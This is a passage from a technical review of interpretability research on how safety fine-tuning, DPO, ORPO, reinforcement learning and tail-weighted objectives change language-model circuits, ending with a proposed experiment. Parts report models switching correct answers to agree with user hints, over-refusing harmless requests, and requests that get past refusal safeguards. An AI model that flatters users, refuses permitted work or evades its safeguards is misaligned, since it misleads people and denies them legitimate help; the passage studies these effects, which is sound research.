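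To find the cause, Jain and colleagues compared a feed-forward layer's weights before safety fine-tuning, $W$, with its weights afterwards, $W+\Delta W$. The change, $\Delta W$, was small and had almost no effect on safe inputs. For an unsafe input $x$, it added $\Delta Wx$ to the layer's original output, $Wx$, mostly in directions that the original layer hardly used. They then set the weights to $W+\alpha\,\Delta W$ and varied $\alpha$. The clusters moved apart as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1. Values above 1 made the supervised model's safeguards harder to get around and did not hurt its performance on safe inputs.

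Jain and colleagues conclude that safety fine-tuning alters a model only minimally. The change is small, but it arguably adds a new feature, because the fine-tuned layer produces a signal that the original layer could barely produce, even if it computes that signal from information earlier layers already supplied. Their results show more clearly that three different objectives led to the same kind of change and differed mainly in the extent of that change.

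Similar clusters appeared in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B in tests with 500 safe and unsafe instructions. But these tests compared Meta's pretrained models with their chat versions, so the differences could come from any part of the chat training, not just the safety training.

### How DPO lowers toxicity

Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Some of these vectors make swear words and slurs more likely. Lee and colleagues (2024) proposed that DPO makes a model less toxic mainly by reducing the activations of the few neurons that add these vectors.

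Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this in four models. They trained a probe to find the direction in each model's final layer that best separates toxic from non-toxic text, then picked the 256 neurons whose vectors were most aligned with it. They set these neurons' activations in the pretrained model to their average values after DPO and changed nothing else. If the simple explanation were right, this patch would reproduce most of DPO's effect. The table shows toxicity scores on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

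| Model | Before DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | After DPO | Share of DPO's effect from the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

The toxic neurons account for at most about a quarter of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest seems to come from tiny changes throughout the feed-forward layers. DPO hardly changed the neurons' vectors but slightly shifted their activations. If a neuron has activation $m$ and vector $v$, and $t$ is the toxicity direction, the neuron contributes $m\,(v\cdot t)$ to toxicity. Toxicity therefore falls when $m$ decreases where $v\cdot t$ is positive or increases where $v\cdot t$ is negative. For between 52 and 58 percent of neurons, the shift reduced toxicity. Most of the others shifted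 the opposite way and cancelled part of the reduction.

When Yang and colleagues patched all the neurons whose contributions had fallen, toxicity dropped about as far as it had under DPO, and further in two of the models. This is limited evidence because they had selected about half of all the feed-forward neurons for having changed in the right direction. A better test is their edit to Llama, which used no information from the DPO model. They changed the activations of 55 percent of the neurons by 1 percent each, choosing the direction of each change from the signs of $m$ and $v\cdot t$. This lowered the toxicity score to 0.241, the same as DPO, although the model did somewhat worse on a measure of text quality.

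These results support the reuse view, since the pretrained model already represented toxicity and small shifts along that representation were enough to reduce toxic output. They also show that a researcher could easily miss a mechanism by examining only its most obvious components. Describing the change as shifts along one representation may still be too simple, because toxicity in GPT-2 Medium seemed to involve several directions, and a neuron could reduce it along one while raising it along another.

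### One circuit behind several biases

Language models often abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example when the user adds "I think the answer is B." A common explanation is that alignment training teaches models to agree with people. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this explanation using multiple-choice questions with four kinds of hint: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and an example with the wrong label.

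The first experiment tested which attention heads made the model switch its answer when the question included a hint. Each head's activations were replaced with those from the same question without the hint, to measure how many switches this patching reversed. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, patching the best eight heads together reversed 69 to 92 percent of the switches across the four kinds of hint. Patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8 percent.

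The circuit seems to predate alignment training. Gupta and colleagues copied the pretrained model's weights for these heads into the aligned model, including those that determine where the heads attend and what they output, and the bias barely changed. Pretrained models also switched answers often when given the questions as plain text, and in that format alignment significantly reduced switching in four of six model families. Alignment had appeared to create the bias because most pretrained models rarely answer correctly in a chat format, so they have few correct answers to switch from.

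The bias appeared in chats after very little training. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama on about 200 general assistant examples, none containing hints, raised its switching rate to that of a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. A final stage of reinforcement learning then made models more sensitive to hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two models, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions from before and after this stage. The swap moved each version's sensitivity 61 to 73 percent of the way to the other's. The six layers lie just below the heads that attend to the hinted option, so training can strengthen a circuit's effect by changing its input.

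Most of these tests used a single run, and the circuit played only a modest role in free-form answers. Following hints is also a different behavior from refusing harmful requests. But the experiments show why even a large new behavior after fine-tuning isn't good evidence of a new circuit.

In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) found a similar pattern when a document in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. The two papers share a lead author, so they aren't fully independent. Gupta and Gupta fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with nine recipes. After DPO, the model followed the document on 96 percent of questions like those in its training data, up from 59 percent. On a separate test, supervised fine-tuning on conflicting documents had a moderate effect, and reinforcement learning had very little.

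They then ranked all 336 attention heads in six of the resulting models by how much each one mattered. Every model shared seven or eight of its top eight heads with the starting model, and three more DPO runs with different seeds shared seven each. None of the starting model's top eight heads were in the top eight for an unrelated memory task. Adding a direction computed from the starting model to that model's activations recovered 35 percent of DPO's gain on another set of questions, without any training. But the starting model had already been through instruction tuning, so the mechanism may not date from pretraining. Gupta and Gupta also acknowledge that a stable set of heads and a stable direction don't rule out new computation elsewhere.

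Fine-tuning can also change how the same heads work together. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, fine-tuned models on mathematical tasks that they initially did badly. Most of the components in each circuit stayed the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as fast as the components did. Part of this gap may come from the method, because a component can remain in a circuit while many of its connections are added or removed. Still, Wang and colleagues rightly point out that many earlier studies found reuse in tasks the model could already do before fine-tuning, when training is less likely to build a new circuit because a working one already exists.

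The size of a change during fine-tuning does not reliably indicate its importance. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the layers that change most are largely unrelated to those containing the components that drive performance.

### Refusal under three training methods

The most direct evidence that the training method shapes refusal comes from Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They started from the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and fine-tuned each one in three ways:

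- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good responses, including refusals.
- Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning also trains by imitation, but each response begins with reasoning about whether the request is safe.
- ORPO, a preference method, combines imitation of a preferred response with a penalty for making a rejected response too likely.

The refusal direction at each layer of the nine resulting models was estimated by running 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and subtracting the average activations for the harmless prompts from those for the harmful ones. Supervised fine-tuning, ORPO and reasoning-augmented training all moved this direction away from its position in the pretrained model. In every model family, the directions after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction after reasoning-augmented training. In Llama and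 Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts peaked in the middle-to-late layers after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, but grew only gradually through the network after reasoning-augmented training.

They then used activation patching to find the five layers in each model with the largest effects on refusal, and patched the feed-forward layers and the most promising attention heads within those five. The table summarizes the results, with patching effects in brackets.

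| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reasoning-augmented | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One attention head dominates and works against refusal (−0.33) | One late feed-forward layer dominates (+0.90) | Effects spread over several feed-forward layers |
| Gemma-2-9B | All components have similar effects | Feed-forward layers dominate, with mixed effects (−0.44 and +0.25) | All components have similar effects |
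| Qwen3-8B | Feed-forward layers dominate | Feed-forward layers dominate, one working against refusal (−0.36) | Feed-forward layers dominate (up to +0.48) |

In Llama, the balance shifted from attention heads to feed-forward layers when the training included reasoning or preferences. In Qwen, feed-forward layers dominated regardless of the training method. The choice of pretrained model therefore seems to matter about as much as the training method.

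Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences between methods to the training objective, but the training data also differed. The two imitation methods used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 prompts from a safety dataset. ORPO needs pairs of responses, so it used 11,179 prompts matched to that safety dataset. A difference between ORPO and supervised fine-tuning could therefore come from ORPO's larger share of safety prompts rather than its objective.

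The reasoning-augmented models are even harder to interpret. Reasoning-augmented and ordinary supervised fine-tuning use the same loss function and differ only in the text the model learns to imitate, so the clearest difference that appears in all three model families comes from the data. It may also reflect timing. After reasoning-augmented training, Gemma and Qwen wrote out their reasoning before answering, so their refusal may not yet have been settled at the end of the prompt, whereas an ordinary fine-tuned model has to be ready to refuse by then.

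Nguyen and colleagues also trained each model only once, all with the same seed. They resampled the prompts to check how stable their component rankings were, but this doesn't measure how much a circuit would vary between training runs. Some rankings were unstable even under this resampling. In Gemma, the average rank correlation was 0.93 after reasoning-augmented training but only 0.45 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.39 after ORPO. When they ran the same Gemma ORPO model twice, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts changed from a refusal to an answer.

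The models also behaved differently. The reasoning-augmented Gemma refused 0.8 percent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 36 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 31.6 percent after ORPO. Models that behave so differently must differ internally. Two models that refused the same requests but used different circuits would be more surprising and more relevant to tail weighting.

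### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared the attention heads a model uses before and after training with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions and found its circuit by learning a mask that keeps the heads needed to change the answer when the question changes. The original model's circuit contained 297 heads. About 68 percent of these remained in the circuit after reinforcement learning, compared with 52 percent after supervised fine-tuning.

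Those percentages partly reflect chance, because the circuits are so large that two random ones would overlap considerably. The supervised model's circuit has about 265 of the network's 576 heads, so a random set of that size would include about 46 percent of the original circuit. For the reinforcement-learning model, with 296 heads, the figure is 51 percent. Supervised fine-tuning therefore preserved only about 6 percentage points more of the circuit than chance would, and reinforcement learning about 17 points more.

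The supervised model did surprisingly little better than chance, given that Gupta and Gupta found that all of the top eight heads survived supervised fine-tuning in a model of the same family and size. The tasks and methods were different, but the two results may also be compatible, because the most important heads could stay in a circuit that includes half the network while many marginal ones enter or leave it.

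Rojas Nunez and colleagues trained the reinforcement-learning model starting from the supervised model, not directly from the original. Its higher overlap with the original circuit could mean that reinforcement learning restored parts of that circuit, as they suggest, or that the circuit-finding method finds a somewhat different set of heads each time. It's hard to tell which, because they tested only one model family on one task.

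They also found that the reinforcement-learning model kept more of the original heads than the supervised model did, even though its output probabilities had moved further from the original model's. This matters for the drift penalty in tail-weighted fine-tuning, because a small change in outputs doesn't guarantee a small change in the circuit, or vice versa.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, made a better-controlled comparison. For each of two pretrained Qwen models, they trained one copy with supervised fine-tuning and another with reinforcement learning, using the same dataset for both. They compared the models using a crosscoder, a type of sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for several models at once. Most features were about equally strong in the original and fine-tuned models. Supervised fine-tuning quickly added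 many specialized features, while reinforcement learning changed the existing ones more gradually.

Shi and colleagues also identified a small group of features that became more active on questions that only the reinforcement-learning model got right. Disabling them made that model worse on a range of tasks, and amplifying them in the original model improved it. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened features that were already there. But the two models differed in their training data as well as their objective. The supervised model learned from complete solutions written by another model, while the reinforcement-learning model learned from its own attempts and whether they succeeded.

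### What these results imply for tail weighting

Different training methods can produce different internal mechanisms. The evidence is strongest for differences in how heavily a model relies on particular components and in the specialized features it adds. None of these studies varied tail weight alone. Switching from supervised fine-tuning to ORPO or reinforcement learning simultaneously changes the loss, the training text, and which examples influence training most.

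Reinforcement learning may even weight some failures in the opposite way to CVaR. GRPO, the algorithm Gupta and Gupta used, compares several answers to the same prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards. If every answer gets the same reward, the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. This happened with 61 percent of the prompts in one of Gupta and Gupta's training sets. A prompt on which the model always fails would have no weight under GRPO, whereas CVaR would give it the most. So we can't treat a comparison of reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning as a rough test of tail weighting.

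The closest comparison is in *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), which studies models that lose some of their safety training when developers fine-tune them for other purposes. The usual remedy limits the average rise in loss on a set of safety examples. But suppose fine-tuning lowers the loss by 0.1 on 90 examples and raises it by 0.9 on the other ten. The average hasn't changed, so the model meets the limit even though it is much worse on those ten. A chance constraint instead limits how many examples can get worse by more than a set amount. It is related to CVaR, but it counts the bad cases instead of averaging their severity.

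Two models trained on the same data, one with each constraint, would differ little except in how they treat the tail, as would the models that Chittepu and colleagues trained with constant and CVaR weights. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of circuits or features for either kind of pair. Liu and colleagues trained a single risk-conditioned model that responds more cautiously to the same prompt at lower values of $\alpha$. Patching activations between risk levels in that model could also show where in the model $\alpha$ has its effect.

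Until someone makes such a comparison, the safer guess is that most fine-tuning reuses circuits the model already has. Applying CVaR to a model that already refuses most harmful requests is likely to strengthen an existing circuit or make it respond to more inputs. The small networks trained under L4 developed a different algorithm, but they started from random weights and had no circuit to reuse.

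Some rare failures may be an exception. Jain and colleagues found that the requests that got past a model's safeguards had activations much like those of safe requests, so the weight change that produces refusals had little effect on them. Strengthening that change would do little to prevent these failures. If these requests were in the training data, their losses would stay high, so a tail-weighted objective would give them the most weight. The model could reduce those losses only by finding another way to distinguish the requests from safe ones, which could require a new feature. Average-loss training on the same examples might eventually produce that feature too, but the examples would have less influence on training while the failures remained rare.

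## How to test whether a tail-weighted objective built a different circuit

Existing methods can make the missing comparison, but each level of change needs a different one. Last-layer retraining can test for a readout change. Model diffing, which compares the internals of two related models, can find features that only one of them has. Detecting an algorithm change requires a causal intervention, such as activation patching.

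With any of these methods, a difference between two recipes counts only if it is larger than the variation between reruns of the same recipe, so the first step is to measure that variation.

### How far apart reruns end up

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured this for three common kinds of fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, to write calls to software functions. They then summarized each trained model as a graph of the features that tend to be active together:

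1. Run 500 passages of general text through the model and record the activations at the last token of each, at layers 14 and 22.
2. Convert the activations into features, using sparse autoencoders trained on the original model.
3. For each pair of features, one from each layer, multiply the two activations and average the result over the passages.
4. Keep the 10,000 pairs with the highest averages as the edges of the graph.

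The distance between two graphs is the number of edges that appear in only one of them, divided by the number that appear in either. If $x$ of the $N$ edges in one graph are missing from the other, the distance is

$$D=\frac{2x}{N+x}.$$

A distance of 0.06 therefore means that about 310 of the 10,000 edges have changed.

Four supervised fine-tuning runs used the same 900 examples and 29 training steps, and differed only in their random seed. The graphs from any two runs were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, or roughly 180 edges. Each was 0.057 to 0.061 from the original model's graph, or roughly 300 edges. Changing the seed moved the graph more than half as far as training did, so a researcher with only one run couldn't have told how much of the change would recur with another seed.

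The distances between reruns form the rerun band. A run is outside the band if it is further from the original model than any two reruns are from each other.

| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the original model | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| Supervised, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
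| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

(The first row includes an earlier supervised run that isn't part of its band. The DPO and GRPO runs used Qwen3-1.7B.)

The result for supervised fine-tuning held when Chen and colleagues increased the reruns to 20, when they trained all of the model's weights instead of a small added set, and when they replaced the graph with four other distance measures. It even held when they replaced the sparse autoencoder with random directions, although they tried only one random set and compared it with the GRPO band. So the effect is a general shift in the activations and doesn't depend on the autoencoder having found meaningful features.

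The DPO runs lie at the edge of their band, and the number of runs outside it doesn't rise steadily with more training. None of the GRPO runs is outside its band, although GRPO raised accuracy on 100 function-calling questions from 53 to about 89 percent. The model may still have changed internally. The accuracy comes from function-calling prompts and the graphs from general text, and a change that all the runs share could be too small to stand out. Chen and colleagues treat a result inside the band as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence that there was none.

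The graph is also fragile. Rebuilding it for an unchanged model on a different type of GPU moved it by 0.03 to 0.037, presumably because small rounding differences reorder the edges near the 10,000-edge cutoff. Chen and colleagues first compared graphs built on different types of GPU and found that the number of DPO runs outside the band rose from 0 to 2 to 4 with more training. They withdrew that finding after rebuilding every graph on one type. Since the GPU effect is about as large as the distance between reruns, much of the band may come from the graph's fragility, which could hide a small real effect of DPO or GRPO.

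### Displacement is not a new mechanism

A pattern in a fine-tuned model may come from the model it started as. Chen and colleagues therefore use a matched-base control. They compute every statistic on the original model too, with the same autoencoder and the same text, and attribute only the change to training. In the GRPO model's graph, the top 1 percent of active layer-22 features receive 42.9 percent of the total edge weight, compared with 42.7 percent in the original model. Shuffling the weights among the edges lowers the GRPO model's figure to about 33 percent. Without the original model for comparison, that drop could be mistaken for evidence that reinforcement learning concentrates activity in a few features.

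Even a change that passes both checks might not affect how the model computes its answers. The supervised model's graph lost 138 edges that the original model and all the GRPO models kept, and 86 of them led to a single feature that responds to numbers, whitespace and formatting. The features joined by those edges had become less active together, but the causal connection between them was no weaker after training. When Chen and colleagues removed the features at the other end of those edges, the formatting feature's activity rose by 5.7 percent in the supervised model and by 4.9 percent in the original.

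They then ran a larger test on 4,816 new passages, with the analysis fixed in advance. Let $A$ be the layer-14 features whose edges appear only in the supervised model's graph, and $B$ those whose edges appear only in the original's. Replacing a set's activations with those from another passage changes the model's output by some amount $\Delta$. If training had built a mechanism out of the features in $A$, they should matter more in the supervised model than in the original, relative to $B$, and this difference should be positive:

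$$\left[\Delta_{\text{supervised}}(A)-\Delta_{\text{supervised}}(B)\right]-\left[\Delta_{\text{original}}(A)-\Delta_{\text{original}}(B)\right].$$

Replacing the features in $A$ changed the supervised model's output at least 12 times as much, on average, as replacing random features that are active equally often. But the features in $A$ mattered in the original model too, and the difference was slightly negative, at −0.016 with 10,000 edges and −0.027 with 5,000. With 2,000 edges, the test was uninterpretable because the features in $B$ had less effect than random ones. Chen and colleagues therefore claim only that supervised fine-tuning displaces the graph, not that it changes the mechanism. A study of tail weighting that measured only the distance between graphs would have no basis for a stronger claim.

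### How many runs are enough?

The supervised runs are about 18 standard deviations outside their band. We can't convert this figure into a probability in the usual way, because the six distances in that band come from only four runs.

Chen and colleagues instead calculate how often the result would arise by chance if the original model were just like one more run. With $k$ reruns, there are then $k+1$ interchangeable models. Call a model the odd one out if its distance from every other model is greater than all the distances among the others. There can't be two such models. If $a$ and $c$ were both odd ones out, then for any third model $g$, $a$ would be further from $g$ than $c$ is, and $c$ would be further from $g$ than $a$ is. Since each model is equally likely to be the odd one out, the probability that it is the original is

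$$p\le\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

With four reruns, the bound is 0.2, no matter how large the effect is. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns, all of them outside the band. For Chen and colleagues' 20-run experiment, the bound is 1/21, or about 0.048. If only one chosen run has to be outside the band, the bound is $1/k$.

The assumption behind this calculation is a bit artificial, because the original model is the starting point of every run and not another run. For tail weighting, it makes more sense to compare two recipes directly. Suppose we train four models on average reward and four on CVaR, each with its own seed, and measure how far each has moved from the original. If the objective makes no difference, all 70 ways of choosing which four models moved furthest are equally likely. Only two of them separate the recipes completely, so the probability of that happening by chance is at most

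$$\frac{2\cdot 4!\cdot 4!}{8!}=\frac{1}{35}\approx 0.029 .$$

Chen and colleagues' supervised and DPO runs pass this test at 29 steps. The two groups' distances from the original model don't overlap, and the gap between the groups is at least five times the spread within either. The recipes also differed in data, learning rate and another training setting, so the test shows that the recipes have different effects, but not that the objective is the reason.

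The limit falls quickly as the number of runs grows:

| Runs per recipe | Lowest possible p | After correcting for three comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.086 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

The last column applies if we compare average reward with CVaR at three values of α, since three comparisons are more likely than one to produce a positive result by chance. Four runs per recipe are then too few, but five are enough.

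Distance from the original model can miss a real difference, because two recipes could move a model equally far in different directions. A better test would measure the distance between every pair of trained models and check whether models from different recipes are further apart than models from the same recipe. To get a p-value, we can repeat the calculation for every way of dividing the models into two equal groups. Eight models have 35 such divisions, so the lowest possible p-value is again 1/35.

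### Finding the features that differ

A crosscoder, the kind of shared dictionary that Shi and colleagues used, can show which features account for a difference. Each entry $j$ in the dictionary, called a latent, has a single strength $f_j(x)$ on input $x$ but a separate direction in each model:

$$h^{\text{base}}(x)\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}},\qquad h^{\text{chat}}(x)\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

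If a latent's direction has zero length in the base model but not in the chat model, the latent appears to represent something that chat training added.

Many of these apparent discoveries are false. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) traced them to the sparsity penalty in standard crosscoders, which adds $f_j(x)$ times the sum of both directions' lengths to the loss.

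One problem, called complete shrinkage, affects features that are weak in one of the models. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. With $f_j$ fixed at 1, training sets the crosscoder's length $d$ for each model to minimize $(\text{strength}-d)^2+\lambda d$. The best length is the strength minus $\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.3$, the lengths are 0.85 and 0, so a feature that both models have appears to exist only in the chat model.

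The other problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder can represent a shared feature with two latents, one for each model. A single latent with a direction of length 1 in both models has a penalty of 2 when it is fully active. Two latents, each with a direction of length 1 in only one model, also have a total penalty of 2, so the loss does not favor the single latent, even though it is the correct description.

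Minder and colleagues developed a check called latent scaling, which finds the multiple of an apparently chat-only latent that best fits each model's activations. If the best multiple for the base model is close to zero, the latent is specific to the chat model. If it is close to the chat model's multiple, both models contain the feature. In a standard crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only latents failed the check. The problems nearly disappeared with BatchTopK, a version that keeps a fixed number of latents active across each batch of inputs, so that using two latents where one would do takes up two of the available places.

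They also tested whether the chat-only latents affect behavior by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the more chat-specific half of the latents closed 50 percent of the gap between the models' predictions near the start of a response, while the other half closed 6 percent. Over full responses, the crosscoder's reconstruction error contained at least as much information about the chat model's behavior as all its latents. A search limited to latents could therefore miss an important change.

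Crosscoders also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started responding to different inputs, so they can't show whether tail weighting built a detector for rare failures or connected an existing detector to more prompts. Telling these apart requires probing the original model for the same direction on many kinds of input. Chen and colleagues also cite a finding that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data share only about 30 percent of their features, so a latent should recur in several independently trained crosscoders before anyone relies on it.

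### Measuring how features share neurons

The toy networks trained under L2 and L4 differed in how they arranged features as well as in which ones they represented. Borobia and colleagues measured this with each feature's leverage, $h_i$, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when other features overlap less with feature $i$. With $F$ features and $d$ neurons, the leverages add up to $d$. If $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\Phi$ is the matrix with all these directions as columns,

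$$h_i=\phi_i^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top)^{-1}\phi_i .$$

Let $m$ be the average of $1/h_i$ over all the features. Their summary measure is then

$$R=\frac{m-1}{F/d-1}.$$

$R$ is the ratio of the interference under the best linear readout to the lowest interference possible for that number of features and neurons. It equals 1 when all features have the same leverage. In the triangle code for three features and two neurons, each leverage is 2/3 and $R=1$. If one feature has its own neuron and the other two share one, the leverages are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and $R$ is about 1.33. As a feature fades out of the representation, its leverage approaches zero and $R$ grows without limit.

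In networks with 50 to 400 neurons and twice as many features, L2 training gave values of $R$ from 18.6 to 32.3, while L4 training gave values within 0.001 of 1. $R$ clearly separates these two objectives, but a low $R$ doesn't show that a network has learned anything, because random, untrained codes of the same sizes had values between 1.003 and 1.019. A code can also have $R=1$ when its features are indistinguishable. For example, if four features share two neurons in pairs, every leverage is 1/2, so $R$ can't distinguish this code, which CVaR can favor, from the one that L4 favors.

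Borobia and colleagues therefore also calculated a threshold for each code. If fewer on-or-off features than this are active at once, a linear readout is guaranteed to detect all of them. For the paired code, detection fails even with one feature active. The L4 networks' thresholds rose from 4.5 with 50 neurons to 10.5 with 400, so detection is guaranteed with up to 4 and 10 active features respectively. The L2 networks' thresholds stayed at about 1. Untrained random codes had thresholds of 3.2 to 8.9, so L4 training added only one or two features. Freezing a random code and training only the readout left the threshold close to the untrained level, because the threshold depends only on the code.

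We could run the same calculation on feature directions from a language model, but differences there would probably be much harder to see. In 40 matrices of directions from released models and their sparse autoencoders, $R$ ranged from 1.006 to 1.20 and varied considerably between layers of the same model. The calculation also weights every direction equally, whether or not the model ever uses it.

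Comparing individual weights has a similar problem. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained two small networks on the same task with different seeds and compared the effective connections between their features. The connections needed for the task matched, but those that exist only because the features overlap did not. Olah and colleagues present these results as very preliminary. If they hold for language models, two models would differ in many connections that do no useful work, so a connection is good evidence of a different circuit only if it recurs across reruns of one recipe and differs between recipes. Interference can also make small networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, so connections that look like noise on ordinary inputs could matter for rare failures, and discarding them would be a mistake.

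### Circuits that operate only on rare inputs

Most of these tools average over inputs, which is a serious weakness here. If tail-weighted training builds a circuit that operates on one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 500 prompts has about a 5 percent chance of including one that activates it. Even then, averaging divides the circuit's activity on that prompt by 500, so its edges would probably fall below the cutoff. Crosscoders have a similar weakness because they minimize average reconstruction error, and learning a feature that is almost never active reduces that error only slightly.

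Testing the models on prompts that cause failures could help, but the results may be too noisy to interpret. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt their graphs from function-calling prompts instead of general text, the distances in the GRPO band became about 25 times as variable, and even the otherwise clear effect of supervised fine-tuning fell within the band. They concluded that this version of the test was uninformative. Prompts that provoke rare failures could produce equally wide bands, so a null result on them would mean little unless the same test could detect a known change.

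Averages also hide failures in circuits that researchers have already found. Researchers usually judge a circuit by how well it reproduces the full model's output on average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) instead searched for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from their models. Two of them, one for the name-completion task that Elimadi used and one for completing documentation in code, failed to match the model even on some ordinary inputs from their own tasks. If a circuit matches its model on 99 percent of prompts, it can have a high average score without explaining how the model handles the other 1 percent. A natural summary would be CVaR, the circuit's average error on, say, the worst 5 percent of prompts.

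A good match on a single prompt isn't enough either, because a poor circuit can match the full model's output by coincidence. Adding components can then make the match worse even as the circuit gets closer to the real computation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes this problem and recommends a pessimistic score that can only improve as the circuit grows. Researchers also need to fix the required faithfulness in advance, since Elimadi found a difference in circuit size at 95 percent faithfulness that disappeared at 85 percent. Elimadi doesn't count either set of connections as a circuit below 85 percent.

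Measuring the failures themselves takes many samples. If a model produces no failures in $n$ independent responses, we can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. Ruling out a rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million responses. A second model trained to find failures, like the one in RePULSe, can reduce this number. If failures make up 2 percent of its samples, a thousand samples would contain about 20, and we could recover the original rate by weighting each one by

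$$\frac{\text{its probability under the model we are testing}}{\text{its probability under the model that found it}}.$$

This estimate leaves out any kind of failure that the second model never finds, so it will tend to be too low. To compare two recipes, it may be simpler to store a fixed set of bad responses and measure how likely each recipe's model is to give them.

### A proposed experiment

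The following is a proposal for an experiment that would combine these methods.

The experiment would start from a small open chat model that has existing sparse autoencoders and fails on some rare kinds of request. Before any training, the researchers would sample several responses from this model to each of about 10,000 prompts and score them all with a reward model. Every run would train on this stored set for the same number of steps, because models that train on their own new responses would soon be training on different data. Training would weight each stored response by how much more or less likely the current model is to write it than the original model was. These weights become unreliable if a model drifts far from the original, so the runs would have to be short.

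The four main recipes would be average reward and CVaR at α = 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. With five runs of each, all with different seeds, the lowest possible p-value after correcting for three comparisons is 0.024.

Some differences between models trained with these recipes would have nothing to do with the tail. CVaR at 0.05 uses only a twentieth of the responses in each batch, which makes its updates noisier. As a control, a fifth recipe would maximize average reward on a random twentieth of each batch. The recipes may also improve at different speeds, and a model that has learned more will usually differ more from the original. The researchers would therefore save each run at regular intervals and also compare the first saved version from each run to reach a preset average reward, so that better average performance couldn't explain any remaining difference.

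Researchers would also need a positive control. They could train a few extra models to refuse any request containing an invented code word, which the original model can't have learned to treat as a reason to refuse. If the analysis doesn't detect that change on rare prompts, it can't be expected to detect one caused by CVaR.

The researchers would then run all the models on two sets of prompts: ordinary requests and requests the original model failed. They would choose the failures before training so that the selection doesn't favor any recipe. They would use half of the failures to look for features and circuits, and keep the other half, including some kinds of failure absent from training, for the causal tests. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.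 Here that would mean writing down, before the final tests, which components should matter, on which prompts and by roughly how much.

The test for an algorithm change needs the most care. Suppose both models represent whether a request is harmful and whether the user presents it as fiction. One model might add up the two kinds of evidence, while the other ignores the fictional framing whenever the request is harmful. The researchers could switch each feature on and off by patching and record the refusal score $s$, then calculate

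$$I=\left(s_{\text{harm, fiction}}-s_{\text{harm}}\right)-\left(s_{\text{fiction}}-s_{\text{neither}}\right).$$

If the scores are 1, 4, −3 and 0 in that order, fiction lowers the score by 3 whether or not the request is harmful, and $I=0$. If the first score is 4 instead of 1, fiction has no effect on harmful requests and $I=3$. A score that can't go any higher would also make $I$ nonzero, so the test should use requests that give both models intermediate scores.

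The table shows which results would support each conclusion.

| Conclusion | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| No detectable change | Models from different recipes are no further apart than reruns on either set of prompts, and the analysis does find the code-word change |
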